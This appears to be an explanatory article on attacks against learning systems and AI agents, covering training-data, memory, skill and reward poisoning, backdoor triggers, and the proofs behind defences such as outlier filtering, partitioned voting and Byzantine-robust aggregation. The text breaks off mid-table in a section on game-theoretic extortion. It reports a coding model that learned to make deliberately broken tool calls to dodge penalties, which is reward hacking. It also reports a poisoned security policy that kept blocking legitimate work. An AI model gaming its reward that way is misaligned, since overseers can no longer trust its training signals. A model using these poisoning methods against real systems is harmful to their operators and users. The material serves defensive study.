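# Defending learning systems from attack: poisoning, manipulation and hijacking of AI agents that learn, and the defences tested against them

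## How a system that learns can be attacked

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. Spam filters, image classifiers and the large language models behind chatbots all work this way. In an AI agent, a language model plans, calls tools such as a web browser, reads the results and acts again. All these systems have a weakness that ordinary software lacks, which is that anyone who can influence the examples can influence the behaviour, often without breaking into anything. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of defences against them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counted more than 11,000 papers on it published between 2021 and July 2024.

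The learner is the part of an AI system whose behaviour changes with data, feedback or experience. The system also has many parts that do not learn, such as access rules and ordinary code.

### Training by small updates

A learner such as a neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Training begins with examples. For a spam filter, each example is an email *x* together with the correct label *y*, "spam" or "not spam". A loss function measures how far the filter's output *f(x)* lies from *y*, and a perfect answer has a loss of zero. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the whole task as a search for the function with the smallest total loss over the training set:

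$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Nobody can solve this directly for a large network, so the training program works towards a solution in steps. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the loss, and calculates for each parameter which way a slight change would reduce that loss. Then it moves every parameter a little in that direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \ell$$

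Here θ is the set of all the parameters, ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The first stage of training a language model uses the same kind of update on ordinary text, with the next word as the label. In reinforcement learning a reward takes the place of the label, and the update makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

The update rule does not use the source of an example, so an email that a spammer planted changes the parameters just as a legitimate one does. Each change is small, and the trained network's behaviour is the result of a great many of them, so it is hard to find afterwards which parameters a bad example changed.

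### The training pipeline and who can reach it

The training pipeline is everything that shapes a learning system, from the first collection of data to updates made while the system is in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, divides the development of a general-purpose system into six stages. Attackers' chances of success depend heavily on which of these stages they can reach.

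Developers first collect data, largely from the public web, and then clean and filter it. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to plant text in the collection. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows planted text through crawling, extraction and quality filtering, any of which may discard it before a model trains on it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) notes that the collection's size can dilute a planted signal but also makes it infeasible to check everything by hand.

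Pretraining, the first training on this vast body of text, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Few outsiders can tamper with the run itself, but insiders and the suppliers of its software can. Mistakes are expensive because fixing them may require training again from scratch.

Post-training follows, and usually begins with fine-tuning on chosen examples of instructions and good answers. These datasets are much smaller and so should be easier to check, but *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that organisations typically get them from crowdworkers and open-source communities and have trouble vetting them. Some developers instead use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so whoever controls the teacher can influence the student.

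Attackers can also target the preferences and rewards used in training, where people compare or rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the answers they liked. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who could only write prompts and vote answers up or down. In simulated feedback logs on small open models, this was enough to make a model assert invented facts to all users. Products that train on their users' votes therefore don't fit neatly into the distinction that *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) makes between pretraining, which anyone on the web can reach, and the later stages, which ordinary web participants cannot.

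After release, many agents go on learning without any change to their parameters, by keeping notes. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on such memories, describes the process with two operations:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

At the end of session *t*, the agent updates its memory *M* with the record τ of what happened. At the start of a session, it retrieves from *M* some context *c* that seems relevant to the new task *x*. A single bad tool result can therefore enter *M* and return as context many sessions later, with no further action by the attacker. Anyone who writes the web pages, emails and documents that the agent reads can influence this stage. Some agents also distil their records into reusable skills, which they later load as instructions. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) treats this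 as a separate trust boundary, because a trusted component has by then rewritten the attacker's material as guidance.

A few products retrain the model's parameters while it is in service. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding tool Cursor turned users' responses into rewards and released a new checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, as often as every five hours. For an earlier model that suggested code completions, Cursor said it took two hours or less to release a checkpoint and collect the user data for the next update. Every user can influence this training. Automatic tests check each update before release, but they check for regressions rather than for an adversary.

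The Cursor account also describes a failure that involved no attacker. The training system initially discarded examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. If a model can find such a gap in the reward during ordinary training, an adversary who searches for one could plausibly find one too.

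### Poisoning, manipulation and hijacking

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang object that the term "poisoning" is too vague on its own, because an attacker may poison a web corpus, a memory or a monitoring log. It also helps to separate attacks by what the attacker does.

Poisoning means planting data, feedback or memories that a system will learn from, in order to change what it learns. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives an old example from email. The attacker uses a blacklisted address to send messages that read like normal correspondence. The system marks them as spam because of the address and trains its filter on them, so the filter begins to treat normal correspondence as suspect.

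Manipulation means steering what a learner learns by behaving strategically towards it, without altering its data store or code. For example, if a sales agent adjusts its prices to its customers' behaviour, a buyer can teach it to open lower by turning down every first offer for a month, even though nothing in the record is false. *OEP* (2026) describes a case close to poisoning, in which an agent draws a wrong general rule from experiences that are correct where they occur but do not carry over to other tasks.

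Hijacking means taking over part of the pipeline, such as a checkpoint, a data-collecting agent or a memory store. NIST points out that some datasets are published as lists of web addresses. An attacker who buys some of the listed domains can replace their content, and anyone who later downloads the dataset will get the attacker's material. Offering a tampered pretrained model for others to build on is also hijacking.

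All three differ from attacks that only fool a finished model. Stickers on a road sign can make a vision system misread it, and a cleverly worded request can get a chatbot to break its rules, but neither changes the model's parameters, so the attacker must repeat the attack each time. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, an early study of a classical type of classifier, describes the attacker's choice as "either to evade or mislead learning". A learned change outlasts the session and affects people who had no contact with the attacker. Undoing it can mean retraining, returning to an older checkpoint or purging a memory. Prompt injection, in which an agent treats text it reads as an instruction, is a one-off attack unless the agent writes the injected text to memory, which makes it poisoning.

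### What an attacker wants, knows and controls

The crudest attacks aim to cause so many errors across the system that its operators switch it off. A targeted attack causes a particular error, such as a false answer about one company, without affecting overall performance. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Ordinary tests are likely to miss it because they do not contain the trigger. In NIST's account of classifiers, a backdoor also requires more from the attacker, who must control some of the training data and later the input as well.

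The attacker's fourth aim is to cause needless refusals, which are easy to mistake for caution. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a defence that writes a new rule after observing a harmful episode. The attacker supplies a genuine harmful episode and never touches the rule store. The defence then writes a rule that stops the original attack but also keeps blocking legitimate work, so an operator who counted only blocked attacks would think the defence had succeeded.

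Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send queries and read the answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may know a model's design but not its parameters. White-box attacks are often unrealistic, but researchers use them to test a defence under the worst conditions. For the same reason, a serious test includes an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

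Attackers also differ in how much control they have. The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, not the number of poisoned items, so a thousand poisoned documents in a billion is a rate of 0.0001%. Ramirez and colleagues report that the older literature usually limits the attacker to less than 30% of the samples, which is a high limit for data collected from the web. In a clean-label attack, the attacker cannot choose the labels, and every planted example has to look correct to a human checker. The usual measure of the result is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's chosen behaviour appears.

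### The question as it was put in 2006

Most of these distinctions go back to Barreno and colleagues, who worked on systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. They classified attacks in three ways. An attack is causative if it changes the training and exploratory if it only probes the trained system. It can be targeted or indiscriminate. It can also violate integrity, by getting something harmful accepted, or availability, by causing so many errors that the system becomes useless. Barreno and colleagues also noted that a system that trains continuously is easier to corrupt, because its behaviour is supposed to change and a gradual attack can be mistaken for a trend.

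Their worked example puts numbers on patience. A detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of the traffic it has accepted. It treats points inside as normal and points outside as alarms, and from time to time it recomputes the average. The attacker wants a particular intrusion, now well outside, to end up inside. The best move in each round is to place points at the edge of the sphere, on the line towards the intrusion. The detector accepts them, its centre shifts, and the next points can lie further out. Early points also act as ballast that makes the centre harder to move later, so spending everything in the first round is wasteful. If the attacker needs a shift of *D* radii and has *T* rounds, the number of attack points *M* must satisfy

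$$M \geq \left(\frac{T-1}{T-D}\right)^{T-1}$$

For a shift of three radii, this gives a minimum of 27 points over four rounds, but only about 10 over ten rounds. With unlimited time, the minimum falls to $e^{D-1}$, a little over 7. If the detector starts with *N* clean points, the attacker needs more, at least $N(e^D - 1)$, so moving a detector built on 1,000 points by one radius takes at least about 1,700. Even this version favours the attacker by assuming that all the new data comes from them.

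Two years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues applied the argument to a real spam filter, SpamBayes, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They made the filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. A narrower version of the attack kept victims from receiving specific emails.

### When the attacker is itself an intelligent system

Automated attackers have existed since at least 2004. Barreno and colleagues mention a demonstration from that year in which John Graham-Cumming trained one spam filter on feedback from another, then used it to find words that would get spam past the other filter. A capable language model can do much more of the attacker's work than that filter, which could only find such words.

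An AI attacker can easily write plausible poisoned text in as many variations as needed, which weakens any defence that looks for clumsy or repeated text. It can also send more probes than a human attacker and choose them better. Barreno and colleagues noted that an attacker who knows nothing about the learner may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, while one who knows the algorithm may need only a few well-chosen ones.

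Most importantly, an attacker can model how the learner updates. The attacker in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) knows how the victim agent improves itself, but cannot see its language model, learned skills or work records. The attacker can still run a copy of the process, test candidate poison on it, and submit only the tasks that work, within a fixed budget. It is reasonable to assume the attacker knows the process, because many such frameworks are open source.

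All of this lets an attacker try the pipeline's existing weak points in less time, though it adds no new ones. A defence that relied on the attacker's limited time therefore loses most of its value.

### Defences and the evidence for them

Protected training uses methods meant to produce a sound model even when some of the data is poisoned. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes defences that remove suspicious samples before training, limit their influence during training, or look for damage or repair it afterwards. Isolation keeps untrusted input away from the learner, or from the parts of the system that act or store. A guard is a separate system that checks another system's inputs, outputs or actions. A low-learning guard rarely or never changes while in use, so an attacker has little opportunity to influence what it learns.

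Barreno and colleagues pointed out early on that the more a learner relies on its data, the better it adapts but the more exposed it is to attack. Researchers working on agents have not found a way to avoid such trade-offs. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* and found no single strategy that did well on robustness, coverage, scalability and running cost together.

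How much to trust a defence depends on the kind of evidence for it. A proof covers every attack within its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of, but guarantees nothing about attacks outside them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change a given result. NIST notes that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on, and that the evidence for most defences is that they have worked in practice.

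For that reason, most of the evidence comes from controlled experiments. These can show that an attack is possible and what resources it requires, but they are weaker support for a defence, because a defence that survives ten attacks may still fail against an eleventh designed to beat it. The checklist in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) is a guide to what to look for in such an experiment: how much data the attacker poisoned, whether the effect survived further training, whether anyone tested if people or software could detect the attack, and how well the model did its normal job before and after.

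Laboratory work always invites the objection that a real product has filters and staff that the experiment left out. Attacks on deployed systems address that objection, but they seldom reveal how many attempts failed or how many succeeded without anyone noticing. Surveys can show which attacks researchers have studied and which defences organisations say they have, but they do not measure how well a given system would withstand an attack.

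## What can be proved about learning from corrupted data

If an attacker adds ten values of 100 to 1,000 honest values between 0 and 1 that average 0.5, the mean rises to (500 + 1,000) / 1,010, or about 1.49. That is higher than any honest value, even though the attacker controls only about 1% of the data. If the program clips every value to the range 0–1 before averaging, the ten poisoned values count as 1 each and the mean rises only to about 0.505. The median, the middle value when all of them are sorted, also hardly moves, because ten extra values at the top shift the middle by five places in a thousand, however large they are.

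The attacker had the same ten values each time, and only the pull of a single value changed. Bounding that pull is the core of robust learning. If every value must lie between *a* and *b*, then *m* poisoned values among *n* honest ones can shift the mean by at most

$$\frac{m\,(b-a)}{n+m}$$

and the defender does not need to know which values are poisoned. Statisticians have long used such tools against outliers. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) names the median and the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging, as widely used choices. They have a price, because an honest value that happens to be extreme loses its influence too.

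### A limit that holds for every learner

Some damage always remains. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out how much. Their learner has to find a rule that separates positive from negative examples. Each example is honest with probability 1 − β, and with probability β an adversary chooses it. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the source of the honest data and the internal state of the learner. If the learner is to keep its error rate below ε, then the adversary's share must satisfy

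$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

A learner can achieve an error rate of 10% only if the adversary controls less than about 9.1% of the examples. The limit applies to any algorithm, however long it runs and however much data it has.

The proof constructs two worlds that give the learner identical training data. Suppose that in world A invoices from strangers are spam and newsletters are legitimate, while in world B newsletters are spam and invoices are legitimate. In world A, the 1,000 honest spam examples are 900 obvious cases and 100 invoices, and the attacker adds 100 newsletters labelled as spam. In world B, the honest spam includes 100 newsletters instead of the invoices, and the attacker adds 100 invoices. Either way, the learner receives 900 obvious cases, 100 invoices and 100 newsletters, all labelled as spam. The attacker corrupts the legitimate mail in the same way.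 Any rule the learner chooses will therefore misjudge at least a tenth of the spam or a tenth of the legitimate mail in one of the two worlds. The attacker supplied 100 of the 1,100 examples labelled as spam, which is the 9.1% in the formula. More data does not help, because it multiplies all the counts equally.

For the finite classes of rules they studied, Kearns and Li also showed that a learner can tolerate any β below ε/4 if it picks a rule that disagrees with as few examples as possible. The limit is therefore right up to a constant factor, although finding that rule may take impractically long. Getting close to the limit also takes a lot of data. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner that operates at a distance Δ below the limit needs at least on the order of

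$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta^2} + \frac{d}{\Delta}$$

examples, where *d* measures how rich the class of possible rules is. Halving the distance quadruples the first term.

Learners for many classes can tolerate any rate of random label errors below one half, but malicious errors are much harder to tolerate, especially for a learner that sees only positive examples. If such a learner must find a rule of the form "all of these features are present" over 100 yes-or-no features, it can tolerate a malicious share of only about ε/99, where ε is the error rate allowed in the learned rule. For an allowed error rate of 10%, that is 0.1% of the examples. It can also matter whether the adversary corrupts a random subset of the examples or chooses which ones to corrupt. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the difference between these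 two cases depends dramatically on whether an efficient algorithm must work for every source of data or only for a known one.

The theorem concerns the average error over ordinary inputs, which is a serious gap when the threat is a backdoor. Inputs that contain a trigger are so rare in ordinary data that a learner can be wrong on all of them and still meet its error target. The later finding that about 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a language model is therefore compatible with the limit, even though that is a tiny share of a pretraining corpus.

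### Removing outliers and bounding the rest

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gives a way to calculate how much damage an attacker could do to a particular dataset, which a general limit does not provide. In its setting, an attacker who knows the clean data and the defence adds poisoned points, and the defender removes outliers before training. A point is removed if its distance from the centre of its class exceeds a threshold, measured either directly or along the line between the two class centres.

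The attacker must then choose points from the region *F* that the filter accepts. If the clean set has *n* points and the attacker adds α*n*, the following quantity bounds the damage:

$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \;+\; \alpha \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

The first term is the loss of a model θ on the clean data. The second is its loss on the poisoned points if the attacker puts them all at the accepted location where that loss is highest. Because the defender trains to minimise the total loss, the final model's total cannot exceed *U*(θ) for any θ, so finding one θ with a low *U*(θ) is enough to guarantee a low total.

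The algorithm searches by simulating both the attacker and the defender. It finds the accepted point with the highest loss under the current model, moves the model a step towards fitting that point and the clean data, and repeats. The lowest *U* it finds is the certificate. The points it collected are themselves an attack, so they also give the defender a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do. If the certificate and the lower bound are close, no other attack can do much more damage than this one.

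The results varied between datasets. On two image tasks, distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, none of the attacks tried raised the test error above 4%, even when the poison amounted to 30% of the clean data. The certified ceilings were 7% and 10%. On IMDB film reviews, poison amounting to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have 89,527 distinct words as features, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive or negative, so an attacker has many ways to create poison that doesn't look like an outlier.

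These figures are for a filter that uses the true class centres. A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that may already be poisoned, so Steinhardt and colleagues tested that case too. The digit classifier remained safe when the poison amounted to up to 5% of the clean data. At 30%, the attack shifted the estimated centre and changed the filter so much that it accepted points far outside the honest region. The classifier's error rose to 40%, from 1% without poison. Barreno and colleagues found the same weakness in their moving sphere.

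The certificate also requires a convex loss, meaning one that is bowl-shaped with no false minima, which rules out neural networks trained end to end. Calculating it requires the clean data, which a defender under attack does not have, so Steinhardt and colleagues present the certificate as a tool for comparing defences at the design stage. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) later showed that better attacks could get past defences based on data cleaning.

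### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A different approach works with neural networks and does not require anyone to recognise a bad item. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proceed as follows:

1. A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns each training item to one of *k* parts. The assignment depends only on the item itself, so adding other items cannot move it.
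2. The defender trains a separate model on each part. Training has to be repeatable, so the program sorts the items first and fixes its random seeds.
3. For each new input, all *k* models vote, and the class with the most votes wins.

A planted item lands in one part and can corrupt one model. In the worst case that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, the answer is certain to survive

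$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, where *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1,000 models vote 620 to 300, with the other 80 votes scattered. The gap is 320, so the answer survives 160 poisoned items, or 159 if ties go the wrong way. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because it removes one item and inserts another that may land in a different part. The same vote therefore tolerates only about 80 altered items.

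The guarantee applies to each answer separately, whatever form the poisoned data takes. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

Accuracy suffers, because each model sees only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the cost on two standard sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10:

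| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned items that at least half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

The method works well on digits, which models can learn from a few dozen examples. On photographs, it withstands only nine poisoned items among 50,000, which is little protection for the accuracy lost. Splitting the data into more parts made the results worse, because models that are right barely half the time do not produce wide margins when they vote. If the defender can trust the images and doubts only the labels, all the models can share visual features learned from the whole set. With this change, and with CIFAR-10 split into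 1,000 parts, the method reached 89.02% accuracy and withstood 392 false labels.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes *n* clean examples to learn, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate only on the order of *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If the conjecture is right, splitting and voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the models in the vote learn from as few examples as any method can. It would also explain the difference between photographs and digits in the table, because photographs take many more examples to learn.

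Training a separate model on each part of the data is much less practical for language models. On CIFAR-10, each photograph trains only one model, so going from 50 to 1,000 parts raised the total training time only from about 75 to 300 minutes on one graphics processor. But a language model trained on a thousandth of the usual text would be far weaker than one trained on all of it. Giving each of the 1,000 models the usual amount would require a thousand times as much text and a thousand pretraining runs. Either way, the operator would have to store every model and run all of them for each word of each answer.

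### Certified results from 2026

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, questioned the worst-case assumption that one false label can change a model's vote. Their method calculates how many false labels it would take to change each model's vote, then finds the fewest that would change the ensemble's outcome. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained on ten parts of the data was certified to withstand up to 26.5% more false labels, for the median image, than one trained on 1,000 parts was under the old assumption. The main results concern infinitely wide networks, whose training is mathematically tractable, and cover only false labels.

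*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the vote to generated text. An image classifier picks one of a few classes, whereas a language model picks each token, a word or piece of a word, from about 50,000, and every choice affects all later ones. Certifying that no token changes is therefore hard, and often unnecessary, since "You should" and "To do this" can begin the same harmless answer. The paper adds a certificate for a narrower claim, that the attacker cannot cause a particular harmful output.

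Their largest test concerned an agent's choice of tool. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts, fine-tuned a copy of an open model with a billion parameters on each, and had the copies vote. For the median request, an attacker would have needed to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the set, to change the call to another valid one. This is close to the strongest guarantee possible with 500 voters. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, against 40% for the model without fine-tuning. The certificate guarantees only that poison does not change the answer, which was wrong a third of the time even without an attack. Running the 500 models one after another on one processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3, although enough parallel hardware would remove the delay.

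Training on human preferences gave much weaker guarantees. When 20 models voted and nine comparisons were poisoned, plain voting could certify the first token of the answer for 46%, 23% and 10% of prompts on three small open models. The text certified to stay unchanged averaged half a token or less. Certificates against a specified harmful continuation covered eight or nine tokens on average. Practical attacks did less damage than the proofs allow for. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the comparisons using an attack that other researchers had published in 2024, voting cut its highest success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. That is encouraging, but the attack was not designed to defeat voting.

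These results apply only to fine-tuning. The 500 models all start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining could be present in every one, and they would then all vote the same way.

### Training spread over many machines

Developers of large models split the work of training among many machines. In each round a central server sends out the current parameters, each machine computes an update from its own data, and the server averages the updates. The weakness of averages described at the start of this section is worse here. A faulty machine with access to the other updates can make the average of *n* updates equal any vector *U* by sending *nU* minus the sum of the others. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that no weighted average can withstand even one "Byzantine" machine, the computer science term for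 a machine that may behave in any way at all.

Two colluding machines can defeat a server that chooses the update closest to all the others. One sends an update so remote that it shifts the average of all the updates, and the other sends an update at that new average. Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule, Krum, that ignores remote updates. If the server expects at most *f* faulty machines among *n*, it scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, and uses the update with the lowest score. Krum can still choose a faulty update, but only one that lies near many honest ones, which limits the harm.

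The proof has two conditions. The number of faulty machines must satisfy

$$2f + 2 < n$$

so 11 machines can include at most four faulty ones. The honest updates must also agree closely, because the rule can hide a bad update inside their natural scatter. With 11 machines and four faulty ones, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues requires the true gradient to be almost 16 times larger than the typical error in one machine's estimate of it. Larger batches of data reduce that error, though only with the square root of the batch size. The condition also becomes harder to meet as training goes on, since the gradient shrinks towards zero near a minimum.

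An attacker can exploit the scatter among honest updates. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with the median. Three honest machines send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is within the honest range but has the opposite sign to the honest mean, so the training step makes the model worse. Against Krum, all the attackers send the same small step in the reverse direction, and Krum selects it under certain conditions. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) concludes that a robust way of combining updates is not enough for provable robustness. The methods with the best current guarantees also reduce the noise in the honest updates.

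In practice engineers tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead of using one. It had no proof until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied one. They measure a rule by its worst case, taking the squared distance between its output and the honest average and dividing by the variance of the honest updates. No rule can bring this ratio below

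$$\frac{f}{n-2f}$$

With 100 machines, ten of them faulty, the floor is 0.125. The proved bounds place Krum between about 1.2 and 6.6, and the strongest form of MultiKrum between 0.5 and 2.6. With 40 faulty machines the floor rises to 2, and it grows without limit as the faulty share approaches one half. These results are also relevant outside distributed training, because a poisoned example, too, affects a model through the update it causes.

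### When an attacker can profitably poison rewards

In reinforcement learning, the attacker can falsify rewards instead of examples. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that, for one broad class of decision problems, whether a small amount of falsification is enough for an attack to succeed depends on the problem itself. In some of these problems, such small attacks fail even when the learner uses an ordinary algorithm with no defence.

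The reason is that a learner generalises from one action to another. For example, a system might value films by their shares of comedy and drama, and an attacker might want it always to recommend a film that is half of each. Whatever the rewards are, the system would value the mixed film at exactly the average of a pure comedy and a pure drama, so the mixed film could never beat both. The attacker could falsify rewards forever without the system settling on the mixed film. If the attacker wanted the pure comedy instead, making drama look bad would be enough.

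Formally, the problem is a linear Markov decision process. The learner plays *T* episodes of *H* steps each. In state *s* it takes an action *a*, which a list of *d* features φ(*s*, *a*) describes. The reward at step *h* is the weighted sum φ(*s*, *a*)·θ<sub>h</sub>, and the chances of reaching each next state are linear in the features too. The attacker has a target policy π† and looks for false weights θ† that solve

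$$
\begin{aligned}
m^* = \max_{m,\,\theta^\dagger}\ & m \\
\text{subject to}\quad & Q^\dagger_h(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge m + Q^\dagger_h(s,a) \quad \text{for every } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s),\\
& \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta^\dagger_h = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta_h,\\
& \lVert\theta^\dagger_h\rVert \le \sqrt{d}
\end{aligned}
$$

at every step and in every state that the target policy can reach. *Q*† is the total reward the learner would expect from an action onwards under the false weights. The first line makes the target action better than every alternative by a margin *m*. The second leaves the reward for the target action untouched, so the attacker pays nothing when the learner obeys. The third keeps the false rewards within a plausible size.

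The theorem is that an attacker can make the learner follow the target in all but a vanishing share of episodes, with total falsification that grows more slowly than *T*, if and only if the margin *m*\* is positive. When it is positive, a learner whose average performance approaches the best possible will deviate from the target ever more rarely, and the attacker has to falsify rewards only when the learner deviates. When the margin is zero, as in the film example, or negative, the total falsification needed to force the target grows at least in proportion to *T*. This last result covers only false rewards that the program can describe, so it does not rule out every scheme that might need less.

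Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks: a car on a hill, a running robot and a pendulum. The tasks are not linear, so a neural network first learned a linear description of each. Where the test predicted vulnerability, the victim adopted the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of cases. Where it predicted robustness, the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases. The match is good for an approximation, though the theorem provides no guarantee for the original tasks.

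Language models usually learn from comparisons between two answers instead of numerical rewards. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that this makes the effect of an attack less direct and harder to predict, and cites a theoretical result that misleading a model may take a large set of added comparisons. Reversing existing comparisons is easier to analyse. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) bases its defence on the fact that reversing a comparison shifts its contribution to the gradient by a vector that doesn't depend on the model's current parameters. In a simple class of models, if ψ is the difference in features between the two answers, *z* the model's current preference score and *c* a constant of the training method, the correct label contributes −*c*σ(−*z*)ψ and the reversed one +*c*σ(*z*)ψ, where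 σ is the logistic function. The difference is *c*ψ, because σ(*z*) + σ(−*z*) = 1. Each reversed comparison therefore has a bounded and known influence, as in the clipped average.

### What the theorems take for granted

Each of these guarantees assumes a limit on how much the attacker controls. A certificate against 160 poisoned items is useful if the defender has reason to think there are fewer. That may be a fair assumption for a curated dataset with named contributors. Nobody can give such a limit for text from the open web, where one person can publish thousands of pages. Krum's limit, *f*, has the same problem if outsiders can register their own machines.

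The proofs also require that changing one item leaves the others unchanged, but in a social network, changing one account alters the data about its neighbours. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends splitting and voting to such data, provided that no item's value can affect which part another item goes to. Web pages that copy one another cause a similar problem, because a single planted claim can end up in many parts.

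Most defences with a proof require a special training method, which few developers will adopt given the loss of accuracy shown above. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) instead certifies unmodified training by expressing the whole process as one optimisation problem. This approach will probably be hard to scale, since Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that an earlier exact method, also based on mixed-integer programming, is practical only for a few hundred training points.

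Most of this mathematics does not cover manipulation. Proofs about poisoning compare the learner's data with the clean data it would otherwise have had. When a buyer refuses a sales agent's first offers to teach it to lower its prices, the data contains no false entry to remove or outvote, and the agent's own prices partly caused the refusals.

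## What game theory shows about opponents that anticipate how an agent learns

A buyer who turns down every first offer for a month is betting on how the sales agent will respond to refusals. Game theorists have studied such bets in much simpler games, mostly with two players and two or three moves each. These games are small enough that theorists can prove how much a player can gain from knowing how the other one learns.

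### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, so in a single game both defect and earn 1. When the same two players play repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves, and cooperation becomes possible.

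Researchers generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair split in the repeated game, until Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a family of strategies that does. An extortioner picks a factor χ and plays so that its average gain above the mutual-defection payoff is χ times the opponent's:

$$s_X - 1 = \chi\,(s_Y - 1)$$

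Here $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the long-run average scores of the extortioner and the opponent. Nothing the opponent does can break this relation, and a longer memory does not help. The extortioner itself only has to remember the last round. For a factor of 3, one such strategy is:

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
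| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

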